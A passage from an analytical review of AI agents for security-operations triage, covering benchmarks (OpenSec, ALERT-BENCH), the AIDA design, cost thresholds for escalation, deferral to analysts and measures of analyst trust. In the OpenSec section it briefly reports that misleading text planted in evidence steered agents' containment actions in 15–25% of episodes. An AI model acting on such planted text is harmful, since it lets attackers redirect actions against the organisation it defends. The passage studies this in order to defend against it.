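No human analysts took the test, so nobody knows how many wrong targets a person would act on in 15 steps. Barnes's prompt also lists every containment tool with usage examples, which may encourage agents to use the tools. He has revised the figures between versions of the paper, and the current version lists 20 scenarios of standard difficulty but reports using 40. If each scenario ran twice, the 40 episodes provide less information than 40 separate scenarios would. Even if all 40 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2's wrong-target rate and 31%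 to 60% for Sonnet's.

Newer models did not solve the problem. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), a leaderboard that Barnes published in February, added Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and the highest wrong-target rate rose to 97.5%. The test limited replies to 600 tokens and ran Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 without a separate reasoning step, which Kimi used by default. These settings may have put some models at a disadvantage, and a SOC that gives a model time to reason before each action might see different behaviour.

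### Where the evidence came from

OpenSec also measures whether an agent checks the evidence before it acts. Its evidence-gated action rate is the share of containment actions for which the agent had already fetched trusted evidence about the target. If an agent isolates a laptop without first opening a trusted record that mentions it, the action fails this test even if the laptop was compromised.

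The measure depends on provenance, or where a piece of evidence came from. Each item in OpenSec has a named source and is labelled untrusted, corroborated or verified. GPT-5.2 looked at trusted evidence about the machine, domain or account before acting on it in 37.5% of cases, compared with 39% for Sonnet 4.5, 43% for Gemini 3 and 54% for DeepSeek.

In Qian's test, one false sentence was enough to change a confident answer, and repeated runs did not reveal the problem. A record of the sentence's provenance, meaning who could have written it, would at least show that the answer depended on a source an attacker controls, which confidence can't show. OpenSec includes misleading text in its evidence for this reason. Obvious attempts to redirect the agents rarely worked, but text that resembled ordinary security material influenced their actions in 15% to 25% of episodes.

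A SOC could turn the measure into a rule that ordinary software enforces. The software would block the agent from isolating a machine unless the agent had opened at least one record about that machine from a source the attacker can't easily alter. In OpenSec, this rule would have blocked 62.5% of GPT-5.2's containment actions, although some of those were probably correct.

Such a rule is only a minimum, because an agent can open a trusted record and ignore what it contains. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same evidence-gated action rate, yet GPT-5.2 hit wrong targets in nearly twice as many episodes. Labels on whole sources can also be too coarse. A web server may accurately log every request, but the requests contain text that an attacker chose, so the address and time in the log are more trustworthy than the request text.

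It is also unclear how agents use provenance labels. Barnes noticed during development that models were less likely to contain anything when the evidence lacked realistic labels and sources, but he has not yet analysed whether they give more weight to verified evidence than to untrusted evidence.

### When a search finds nothing

Agents can also close alerts on too little evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ALERT-BENCH, which replays the logs of a simulated company through a working SIEM. An agent gets one alert, decides what to search for, and then closes or escalates the alert. The main test has 1,247 alerts from four days, 225 of them related to an attack.

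Tsegai and colleagues compared five ways of organising an investigation, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025:

- Direct-Prompt makes a few searches and answers.
- ReAct uses each result to choose the next search.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote.
- Self-Refine criticises its first decision and revises it.
- Chain-of-Verification writes checking questions, answers them and then decides.

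Direct-Prompt did best and used the fewest tokens, but it still closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification used the most tokens and closed 70.2%. Self-Consistency, which takes a vote among several answers, still closed 54.2%.

Many of these mistakes followed searches that returned no records. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty and 30.3% when at least one found something. For benign alerts, finding records changed each approach's results by less than three percentage points. The agents seem to have treated an empty result as a sign of safety, and none of the five approaches required them to check whether they had searched enough.

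An empty result is evidence of safety only if an attack would probably have left a record in the place the agent searched. Suppose a password-guessing attack leaves failed logins in a log 95% of the time, and benign activity leaves none 99% of the time. If the agent searches that log for the right period and finds no failed logins, it should divide the odds of an attack by about 20. If it searches the wrong hour, the result will be empty whether or not there was an attack, so the odds should not change.

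In ALERT-BENCH, an empty search was almost no evidence that an alert was harmless. Across the five approaches, agents closed alerts 1,148 times after finding no records, and in 211 of those cases (18.4%) the alert was an attack. Attacks made up 18.0% of all alerts, so an attack was no less likely after an empty search.

Whether an agent's searches found anything could therefore be a useful trust signal, because it is available before anyone knows the right answer. A SOC could prevent alerts from being closed automatically when the investigation found no records. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) takes a broader approach, estimating an agent's chance of success from everything it did instead of only its final answer.

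Agents also stop too early when they hunt for attacks without an alert to start from. Security Today (2026) covers a benchmark in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found about 2% of the malicious events and often stopped investigating because they concluded that the task was complete. A defender does not know how many malicious events there are to find, whereas an attacker knows when a break-in has succeeded.

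### Self-review that broke correct decisions

In ALERT-BENCH, asking agents to check their own work introduced many more errors than it fixed. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 correct ones wrong.

The two methods made opposite mistakes. Self-Refine mostly changed closures to escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification mostly changed escalations to closures, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine had found no new records and had only reinterpreted what it already had.

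Disagreement between the methods was more informative. The best single method caught only 134 of the 225 attack alerts. A SOC that escalated every alert flagged by at least one of the five methods would have caught 199 (88%), but it would also have raised 143 false alarms and had to run all five investigations on every alert.

### What AIDA changes

Tsegai and colleagues used these results to design AIDA, which divides an investigation among four components:

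1. The Strategist, a language model, requests searches and commits to a verdict.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
3. The Adversary, another instance of the language model, sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and missing evidence.
4. The Judge, a third instance, makes the final decision or asks for another round of searches.

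AIDA's prompts instruct the agents not to close an alert just because they found no corroborating activity. The agents can close it only if they find a benign explanation or the alert's own content shows no sign of an attack.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. Its F1 was 0.958, compared with 0.744 for Direct-Prompt. AIDA also searched more before closing an alert than before escalating one, which the other approaches did not do consistently.

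The reduction in missed attacks came from the Strategist, not the Adversary or the Judge. The Judge changed only 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, each time closing a benign alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. The Strategist must therefore have caught the same 218 attack alerts by itself, with 43 false alarms and an F1 of about 0.90. Independent review removed most of the false alarms without reversing a correct decision, a clear improvement over self-review. But it caught none of the attacks the Strategist had missed, and with GPT-4.1 the Judge never asked for a second round of searches.

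A smaller test on 300 alerts supports the same conclusion. The Strategist alone had an F1 of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the full system, a difference that could be due to chance. The full system used more than five times as many tokens as the Strategist alone.

The Strategist's instructions may explain much of its advantage over Direct-Prompt. They state that, for scanning and other single-step events, the alert is often the only evidence. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack. Giving Direct-Prompt the same instructions would show how much of the advantage comes from them and how much from the four-part design.

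AIDA also shows the limits of a separate verifier as a trust signal. The Adversary gives each challenge a strength from 0 to 1. The strength was at least 0.8 for all 31 verdicts that the Judge overturned and at most 0.2 for the other 1,216. All 19 of AIDA's final errors were among those 1,216. If a SOC sent strongly challenged alerts to an analyst, the analyst would review 31 decisions that AIDA had already corrected and none of its final errors.

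### A two-line program that beats AIDA

Every alert carries the number of the detection rule that produced it. In ALERT-BENCH's main test, rule 31101 (a web server error) accounts for 187 attack alerts and no benign ones. Rule 31151 (repeated errors from one source) accounts for another 33 attack alerts and again no benign ones. A program that escalated alerts from these two rules and closed everything else would beat AIDA without reading a single log:

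| Method | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 1 | 0.744 |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 | 0.958 |
| Lookup of two rule numbers | 5 | 0 | 0.989 |

The lookup has an unfair advantage, because choosing the two rules requires knowing the answers. It would also be a bad detector in most companies, where broken links and faulty software cause web server errors every day. But its score shows that a system can do well on the test by learning that one kind of alert is always an attack. A high F1 on this test is therefore weak evidence that an agent can weigh the circumstances of an individual alert.

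The attack alerts are also very similar. The two rules cover 220 alerts, the same number that came from scanning a website for hidden directories or WordPress weaknesses. AIDA caught 217 of these scanning alerts but only one of the five other attack alerts, which are too few to measure its performance on other attacks. Many SOCs would regard such scans as what Yang and colleagues call attack attempts, and might not want a separate escalation for each request.

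The findings on empty searches and self-review still stand because they compare decisions on the same alerts. The agents' failures look worse given that a program can solve the task by rule number. However, the findings come from one older model, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. AIDA's results varied widely between models, with an F1 of 0.952 for the small open model Qwen3.5 9B and 0.098 for Llama 3.1 8B on the same 300 alerts.

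A second simulated attack provides better evidence for AIDA because it includes password cracking, remote control of a server and data theft. Among 337 alerts, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 that were part of the attack and raised two false alarms. It missed one attack alert because the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan. The search returned only the original alert, and the Adversary and Judge relied on the same incomplete evidence when they accepted the Strategist's conclusion. Repeating the rule-number check on this second set would show whether it is a harder test.

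Attacks are also far more common in both tests than in most SOCs. In the SOC with 10,000 alerts and ten attacks a day, AIDA would escalate about 127 alerts a day if its detection and false alarm rates matched those in its main test. Only about 8% of those escalated alerts would be attacks, and running AIDA with GPT-4.1 would cost roughly $1,090 a day.

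## How certain must a system be before its output is acted on?

How certain a system must be depends on the action and on how much harm a mistake would do. If AIDA escalated 127 alerts a day and about 8% of them were attacks, most SOCs would want an analyst to give each one a ten-minute check, but few would let software disconnect 127 machines.

### A threshold from two costs

Suppose a SOC can either close an alert or escalate it, and the alert has a probability p of being an attack. Let C_FN be the cost of a missed attack (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Closing the alert does harm only if it is an attack, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. Escalating it wastes effort only if it is benign, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Escalation is cheaper when

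(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and solving for p gives the decision threshold:

t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

t* depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If both are equally bad, t* is 0.5. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, t* is 1/11, or about 9%, and if it is 100 times as bad, t* is about 1%. The formula assumes that correct decisions have no downside and that p is a calibrated probability at the SOC's own base rate.

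### Passing the case to a person

The choice is more realistic if the system can also isolate the laptop or refer the alert to an analyst. Suppose that a missed attack is as bad as 100 analyst reviews, wrongly isolating a laptop is as bad as 20, and a review always gives the right answer. If p is the probability that the alert is a real attack, the expected losses, measured in analyst reviews, are 100p for closing the alert, 20(1 − p) for isolating the laptop and 1 for referring the alert.

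| Probability of an attack | Close | Isolate | Refer | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 19.9 | 1 | Close |
| 0.08 | 8 | 18.4 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.50 | 50 | 10 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.97 | 97 | 0.6 | 1 | Isolate |

Closing an alert has a lower expected loss than referring it when 100p < 1, so the SOC should close alerts with p below 0.01. Isolating has a lower expected loss than referring when 20(1 − p) < 1, so the SOC should isolate when p is above 0.95 and refer everything in between. This is a version of Chow's rule, under which a system should decline to decide whenever its best decision has a higher expected loss than declining.

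If the machine is a production server and wrongly isolating it costs 500, the upper threshold rises to 0.998. The lower threshold stays at 0.01 because it depends only on the costs of a review and a missed attack. A SOC therefore needs a separate isolation threshold for each kind of machine.

A threshold of 0.998 is easy to calculate but hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that isolations are right at least 95% of the time, a SOC needs 59 correct isolations in a row. For 99.8%, it needs 1,497. With ten attacks a day, that would take at least 150 days without a mistake, and attacks may change during that time.

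### Reviewers who make mistakes or take too long

If the analyst misses one attack in ten but never mistakes benign activity for an attack, referral costs 1 + 10p, because each referred attack has a 10% chance of costing 100. The lower threshold rises only from 0.010 to 0.011, but the upper one falls from 0.95 to 0.63 for the laptop and from 0.998 to 0.978 for the server. A less reliable analyst makes more automation worthwhile, because the analyst may wrongly dismiss a very likely attack.

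*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a similar analyst, who recognises 90% of attacks. The detection system catches 98.4% of attacks and wrongly flags 14.3% of benign activity. The SOC acts without review on any alerts the analyst can't reach.

| Share of alerts the analyst can review | Attacks acted on | Benign activity acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
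| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

Reviewing every alert nearly eliminates wrong actions but misses almost one attack in ten. With penalties of 100 for a missed attack, 20 for a wrong action and 1 for a review, full review still has a lower total penalty than reviewing 12% of alerts, unless attacks make up more than about a fifth of all activity. These figures assume the analyst is equally accurate on every alert regardless of volume, which favors full review.

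Delay has much the same effect as missed attacks. If an attack does 5 units of damage per hour and a referred alert waits two hours for a perfect analyst, the expected loss from referral is again 1 + 10p, and the upper threshold is again 0.63. The intruder at the supercomputing centre downloaded files within two minutes, so even a short queue is too slow for some attacks.

Isolating the machine first and reviewing the alert afterwards can be better than doing either alone. If isolating a benign laptop for the two hours until the review costs 4 instead of 20, the expected cost is 1 + 4(1 − p). This is the lowest of the four options when p is between about 0.29 and 0.94.

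### When there are not enough analysts

So far, each review has counted as a fixed loss of 1. That is too low if analysts can't review everything the thresholds refer to them. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, cite earlier work in which large organisations received up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) quotes an estimate of up to 67%.

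When hours are short, analysts should review the alerts for which a review saves the most. Suppose the laptop thresholds refer 100 alerts a day, in three groups:

| Probability of an attack | Alerts | Cheapest action without review | Its expected cost | Saved by a perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 80 | Close | 3 | 2 |
| 20% | 15 | Isolate | 16 | 15 |
| 60% | 5 | Isolate | 8 | 7 |

If analysts have time for only 15 reviews, they should review the alerts at 20%. The five at 60% are more suspicious, but automatically isolating those laptops is a fairly good alternative to a review. The SOC would get the same result by treating a review as if it cost 10, which moves the thresholds to 0.10 and 0.50. If the SOC doesn't let software isolate anything, the only alternative to a review is closing the alert, so analysts should start with the highest scores.

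Because the wait depends on the queue, the best thresholds can change from hour to hour. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that can pass cases to a limited number of experts, and lets the penalty for deferral vary with the state of the system. Suppose two analysts together complete 12 reviews an hour. With no alerts waiting, the threshold for isolating a machine is close to 0.95, but with 24 waiting it falls to 0.63, or lower if the new case delays others. An attacker could exploit this by setting off a flood of minor alerts, which would make the SOC isolate machines on weaker evidence.

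Freitas and colleagues developed the ranking method behind Queue Assistant, a feature of Microsoft Defender. The method adds up points for each component of an incident, such as the detector that fired, the attack technique and any critical machine involved. Rare components add more points, and each repeat of the same component adds fewer than the last. The score is meant to reflect urgency rather than the probability of an attack, since a real attack may have little impact. In queues from 1,000 organisations, experts endorsed 92.8% of the incidents that the method ranked in the top ten. After launch, analysts viewed alert details 17.5% more often than when Defender sorted incidents by severity. This increase suggests the ranking drew their attention, but it doesn't measure whether they stopped more attacks.

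A SOC can also protect analysts' time by capping the share of escalated alerts that turn out to be benign. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, set their strictest cap at 10%. In a SOC with ten attacks among 10,000 daily alerts, this would allow at most one false alarm a day. A SOC that required a 90% probability of attack before escalating any alert would be treating a wasted review as nine times as bad as a missed attack. The 10% cap is somewhat looser because it applies to the average across escalated alerts, but it is still much stricter than escalating at a 1% probability.

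Ghifiardi and Rachman report that three methods met the cap on 74,909 labelled alerts, half of them threats, but the evidence is weak. The SIEM's own classification of each alert nearly reproduces the analysts' verdicts, with an AUROC of 0.995, yet a logistic regression that used this classification as an input reached only 0.798, which is hard to explain. The best method's top-ranked groups held about 11,000 alerts, none of them benign, but about half of its top 10,487 individual alerts were benign. Their work is more useful for defining the problem than as evidence for any of the methods.

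### Learning to defer

A threshold on the model's score does not account for analysts being better at some kinds of alert than others. Suppose a classifier has an 80% chance of being right about each of two alerts, one for a remote-control program and one for a disguised script. Analysts are right about 95% of alerts like the first, because they know which colleagues use the program, and 70% of alerts like the second. If all mistakes are equally harmful and reviews take little time, the SOC should refer the first alert to an analyst and let the classifier decide the second.

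Learning to defer is a family of methods that look for such patterns in data. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* cites Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) for the idea. One approach leaves the classifier as it is and learns only when to pass a case on:

1. Collect past alerts for which the SOC knows the classifier's output, the analyst's decision and the right answer.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's mistakes and the analyst's mistakes cost on each kind of alert.
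3. Refer a new alert if the analyst's expected cost, including the review, is lower than the classifier's.

Another approach trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier can specialise in the cases it will keep.

*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020), a study of medical treatment, defines the reward for deferring to a doctor as the reward for whatever the doctor does, plus an adjustable bonus that encourages deferral. The formula doesn't require assuming that the doctor is right. A SOC with few analysts would probably replace the bonus with a penalty, because each review takes time away from other alerts.

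The main obstacle is a lack of data, because a SOC learns how good its analysts are only on the alerts they have reviewed. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* addresses a version of this problem in which feedback arrives late and only for deferred cases. A system that starts out closing one kind of attack alert will therefore get no evidence that this is a mistake unless the SOC also sends a random sample of those alerts to analysts. Gathering this evidence is slow when attacks are rare, and a rule learned from one team may work poorly for the team that replaces it.

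In *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to SOCs with a system that learns from analysts' feedback. According to Ndichu and colleagues, it reduced deferrals by 37% in one test, but the feedback was simulated, so the test can't show whether the system has found real differences in what analysts are good at.

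### Three rules on 82,332 network records

Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation is the most direct test of cost thresholds in triage. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on the public traffic data, known as UNSW-NB15, and treated each record in its test portion as an alert. A missed attack cost 10 and a false alarm 1, which makes t* 0.0909. They compared three rules, each standing for a simulated analyst with a different display:

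- **Baseline:** the analyst sees only a label and escalates when the score is at least 0.5.
- **Misaligned:** the analyst sees the uncorrected score and escalates when it is at least 0.7.
- **Aligned:** the analyst sees a calibrated score, an uncertainty label and a recommendation, and escalates when the score is at least 0.0909. A safety override also escalates alerts with high uncertainty.

Chowdhury and Tanvir don't say how many test records are attacks. *Intrusion Detection using Spatial-Temporal features based on Riemannian Manifold* (2021) and *Feasibility of Supervised Machine Learning for Cloud Security* (2018) both count 37,000 benign records and 45,332 attacks in the official test file. The total matches the 82,332 records that UNSW, the university that produced the data, lists on its page. If Chowdhury and Tanvir used the whole file, two rules that need no classifier can join the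 comparison:

| Rule | Classifier | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Logistic regression | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Misaligned | Logistic regression | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Aligned | Logistic regression | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Baseline | Random forest | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Misaligned | Random forest | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Aligned | Random forest | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |
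| Escalate everything | None | 0 | 37,000 | 37,000 |
| Close everything | None | 45,332 | 0 | 453,320 |

The aligned rule costs 17% more than escalating every alert when the classifier is logistic regression, but about half as much as escalating everything when it is a random forest.

The failure with logistic regression also shows a calibration problem. The aligned rule closed 18,890 alerts, and 2,286 of them (12.1%) were attacks. Each closed alert had a calibrated score below 9.09%, so the scores were still too low on average after recalibration, and using them in the cost formula led to missed attacks. These decisions would beat escalating every alert only if a missed attack cost less than about 7.3 times as much as a false alarm.

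Chowdhury and Tanvir attribute a rise in missed attacks to misaligned confidence. Misses rose 37% above the baseline with logistic regression but only 0.4% with the random forest, where the total cost fell slightly because there were fewer false alarms. Aligned signals reduced cost from the baseline about sixfold with logistic regression and fifteenfold with the random forest, less than the "orders of magnitude" claimed in the abstract.

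Even those reductions look better than they are, because the baseline is weak. At a threshold of 0.5, the random forest classified 52% of the records correctly, fewer than the 55% it would have got right by labelling every record an attack. Lowering the threshold is bound to help a great deal when a classifier is this poor and misses count this heavily.

The aligned rule changes both the threshold and the scores, so a fair test of the display would also apply the 0.0909 threshold to the uncorrected scores. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed an experiment with 40 people but have not yet run it. It would measure real decisions, but the aligned display would still combine three changes, so the results would not show which of them helped.

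The safety override never changes a decision, because it applies to calibrated scores from 0.45 to 0.55 and the rule already escalates every alert above 0.0909. It would matter only if t* were above 0.45, which would mean that a missed attack cost less than about 1.2 times as much as a false alarm. Moving the uncertainty band to just below t* would not help much, because escalating everything in that band is the same as lowering the threshold. An override adds something only if it uses information that the score lacks, such as how unfamiliar the alert is.

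Chowdhury and Tanvir say they found the same pattern for cost ratios from 5:1 to 20:1, but they publish no figures for the other ratios. They also put no limit on analysts' time. The aligned rule escalates about 77% of all alerts with either classifier.

That may be tolerable when 55% of alerts are attacks, but not in most SOCs. If the random forest had the same error rates in the SOC with 10,000 alerts and ten attacks a day, it would raise about 4,900 false alarms, at a cost of about 4,900, whereas closing every alert would cost 100. Correcting the scores for the lower base rate would remove many of these false alarms, but the study doesn't test this.

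### How Microsoft trades coverage for precision

*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes Copilot Guided Response, a Microsoft product that gives SOC analysts advice only when its models are confident enough. One random forest grades each incident, a group of related alerts, as a true positive, a false positive or a benign positive (merely informational activity). Another recommends containing an account, isolating a device or stopping a virtual machine.

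Freitas and Gharib tested the triage model offline, using the cut-off that best balanced precision and recall, and it averaged 87% precision and 86% recall. For the live product, they set a stricter cut-off intended to make recommendations right 90% of the time, and the product then gave triage advice on only 41% of incidents. SOCs don't grade every kind of incident, so gaps in the training data also limited coverage. The paper's introduction pairs the 87% precision with the 41% coverage, but the precision comes from the offline tests and the coverage from the live product.

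The containment model was almost always right in offline tests, with an F1 of 0.99, and in use it covered 62% of alerts. This is partly because it chooses from only three actions. Analysts take no action on most alerts, and some of the actions they do take are not among those three.

In one region's test reported by Freitas and Gharib, the model gave the wrong grade to 220 of the 1,149 incidents that were true positives, or 19%. A SOC that closed incidents based only on the model's grades would therefore miss nearly one in five real threats. Freitas and Gharib describe this error as rare, at 2.4%, but that figure is its share of all 9,160 incidents in the test.

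The costs from the laptop example suggest why these grades work better as advice. Of the 8,103 incidents the model graded as false or benign positives, 2.7% were real threats, so closing one without review would cost 2.7 on average, compared with 1 for a perfect review. Of the 1,057 it graded as true positives, 88% were real, so isolating the laptop each time would cost 2.4 on average. Review costs less in both cases, although the model's most confident grades might still justify automation.

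A target of 90% precision is also weaker than a threshold of 0.9 on each output. If 90 recommendations each have a 95% chance of being right and ten have a 45% chance, the average is still 90%. Before automating an action, a SOC needs to know how often the least certain outputs above the cut-off are right, because a stricter cut-off would remove those first.

Freitas and Gharib say that full automation is often impractical because it needs very high confidence, such as 99%, to avoid disabling critical equipment. That figure lies between the thresholds of 0.95 for the laptop and 0.998 for the server.

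### Who sets the costs, and how much they matter

The costs of 100, 20 and 1 are invented, and Chowdhury and Tanvir likewise chose 10 to 1 as a representative ratio. A SOC can measure how long an average review takes, and the team that runs a server can estimate what an hour offline would cost. The cost of a missed attack is much harder to estimate, because most missed attacks do little harm and a few are disastrous.

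Suppose a review costs $10 and one missed attack in 1,000 leads to a breach, which IBM estimated costs $4.88 million on average. A missed attack then costs about $4,880 on average, or 488 times as much as a review, so the SOC should close alerts without review when the probability of a real attack is below 0.2%. If one missed attack in ten leads to a breach, the threshold falls to 0.002%, and the SOC should review nearly everything. The threshold is inversely proportional to the share of missed attacks that lead to a breach, which the SOC may not know to within a factor of 100.

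The harm from wrongly closing an alert also depends on how many alerts the attack sets off. The database intrusion set off about 1,100, and closing one of them does almost no harm if an analyst investigates another in time. Chowdhury and Tanvir assign a penalty of 10 to every missed record, even though several records may belong to the same attack. Combining related alerts into incidents before applying a threshold reduces this problem.

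An organisation can also infer from its current practice how it weighs missed attacks against reviews. If its analysts routinely investigate a type of alert that is an attack one time in 200, they are acting as though a missed attack were at least 200 times as costly as a review. Managers may find it easier to judge whether that ratio is reasonable than to come up with one themselves. Past behaviour can mislead, since analysts may be investigating those alerts only because a contract requires it.

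Sometimes a vendor makes the choice, or a model learns it, without anyone stating how much each kind of error matters. Microsoft's researchers can multiply the weight of a component in Queue Assistant by 0.1 to 2, and they keep the exact values secret. They have built a way for customers to halve or double a component's weight through repeated feedback, but have not switched it on. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) presents a system that can automate analysts' triage decisions. Any system that learns to copy such decisions will also copy how much weight they implicitly give to each kind of error, including the effects of fatigue and pressure.

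The people who decide how serious each kind of mistake is may not be the ones it harms. Managers are likely to blame the SOC for a missed attack, while a sales team loses an afternoon of work when software isolates its server. If the SOC considers only the harm to itself, it will isolate machines too readily, whereas a business unit that does the same will forbid isolation altogether. They should agree on how serious each mistake is before an incident, when neither side knows which one will happen.

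Large uncertainty about costs does not always change decisions. The isolation threshold doesn't depend on the cost of a missed attack if the reviewer is perfect. If the reviewer misses one attack in ten, doubling that cost from 100 to 200 lowers the laptop's isolation threshold from 0.63 to 0.48, but this only affects decisions about alerts that score between those values.

The SOC can check how much a disagreement about costs matters by recalculating the thresholds for the lowest and highest plausible costs and counting the alerts that would change category. The 100 referred alerts from earlier contain 8.4 attacks on average. If the other 9,900 alerts that day contain the remaining 1.6, and reviewers make no mistakes and have enough time, the SOC should refer the same 100 alerts whether a missed attack costs as much as 34 reviews or 6,000. Most real tools give a wider spread of scores, so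 some alerts will lie near a threshold. The importance of the disagreement depends only on how many of those alerts there are and how much harm they could do.

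## Do analysts follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong?

Referring an alert to an analyst prevents a mistake only if the analyst disagrees with the system when it is wrong. An analyst who always agrees with the system adds cost and delay without changing accuracy. An approval step likewise stops only the mistakes that the approver notices.

### 91% agreement, a quarter of errors caught

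Suppose a triage tool labels 100 alerts as attack or benign and gets 80 right. An analyst reviews every label and either follows or overrides it. With only two labels, overriding a wrong one always gives the right answer, so there are four possible outcomes:

| | Analyst follows | Analyst overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right (80) | 76 correct decisions | 4 wrong decisions |
| Tool is wrong (20) | 15 wrong decisions | 5 correct decisions |

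Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right, as the analyst did on 76 of the 100 alerts, and overriding it when it is wrong, as the analyst did on 5. Following the tool on 15 wrong labels was over-reliance, and overriding it on 4 correct ones was under-reliance. The analyst agreed with the tool on 91% of alerts, but final accuracy was only 81%. The analyst's review raised accuracy by one percentage point, because it corrected 5 of the tool's 20 errors and introduced 4 new ones.

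Agreement alone is almost no guide to how good the decisions are. An analyst who followed all 80 correct labels and 11 wrong ones would also agree 91% of the time, and would be right 89% of the time. One who followed 71 correct labels and all 20 wrong ones would agree just as often but be right only 71% of the time. An analyst who followed 70 correct labels and 5 wrong ones would agree only 75% of the time but be right 85% of the time.

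It is more informative to report how often the analyst follows the tool when it is right (95% here) and when it is wrong (75%). The difference between these rates reflects how well the analyst can tell good outputs from bad ones. An analyst who followed a random 91% of the tool's labels would have a difference of zero and an accuracy of about 75%, which is worse than never overriding the tool. A SOC should also count missed attacks and false alarms separately, since correcting five false alarms is worth much less than catching five attacks the tool missed.

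The four outcomes don't show what the analyst would have decided alone. The 15 errors the analyst followed may have been hard cases that would have fooled anyone. An evaluator can find out by recording the analyst's own judgement before showing the tool's. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) used a similar design, in which participants looked for phishing emails or intrusions, first alone and then with a language-model assistant. People may also improve between the two rounds through practice, so this kind of experiment needs a comparison group that works unaided both times.

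### What questionnaires and behaviour each miss

Trust questionnaires ask people to rate a tool, for example on how reliable or predictable it seems on a scale from 1 to 7. Unlike a log of decisions, they can record what people expect of the tool before they use it. But a rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy, and a general rating doesn't show which outputs the person would doubt. People may also give answers that make them seem careful. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, warn that the security staff they interviewed may have overstated how thoroughly they check a language model's output.

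Behavioural measures include how often analysts follow the tool, how long they take and whether they open the evidence. These measures don't depend on people describing themselves accurately, but they don't show why analysts acted as they did. An analyst may follow a label after checking it, or because their shift is about to end. They may decide quickly because they are careless or because the alert is easy.

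Measuring both how much analysts say they trust a tool and how often they follow it is useful when the two conflict. If analysts report little trust in a tool but follow nearly all its recommendations, they may lack time to check them, in which case training them to be more sceptical would not help much.

### Can a program measure the gap in trust?

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, combined questionnaires and behaviour in a chatbot that estimates its user's trust during the conversation. It calculates

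Δ = H − M

where H is the estimated trust of the human and M is the estimated trustworthiness of the machine, both from 0 to 1. If Δ is above a small threshold, the program records over-trust, and if Δ is below the negative of that threshold, it records under-trust. In either case it displays a warning, and the chatbot may also receive new instructions, for example to correct an answer or explain its limits.

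The program calculates the initial value of H by converting each questionnaire answer to (answer − 1)/6 and averaging the results. After that, H depends mostly on whether the user accepts each response (weight 0.845) and partly on the user's ratings (weight 0.155).

M starts at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. A researcher, whose role the participants don't know about, then labels events as good or bad and rates their severity. The program uses Dempster-Shafer theory to turn these labels into three amounts that add up to 1: belief that the system is trustworthy, belief that it is untrustworthy, and belief that the evidence doesn't assign to either. M is the belief that the system is trustworthy plus half of the unassigned belief. These two amounts start at 0.85 and 0.15, which gives 0.925.

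Both estimates run from 0 to 1, but Ding and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established that the two scales are comparable. All 15 participants began in "under-trust" before using the chatbot, because their questionnaires gave an average H of 0.658. To count as well calibrated on the legal task, where the threshold was 0.06, a participant would have needed an average answer of at least 6.2 out of 7. There is no reason to think that 6.2 on a questionnaire is the right amount of trust in a model that answers 92.5% of exam questions correctly. Some of the scoring was also backwards, since participants who worried more about privacy got a higher trust score.

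Another problem is that M falls when the researcher labels a fault, before the participant sees the faulty response. In one legal session, M fell to 0.492 while H stayed at 0.876, so the program recorded the session's largest over-trust gap before the participant had read the answer. H fell to 0.650 one step later.

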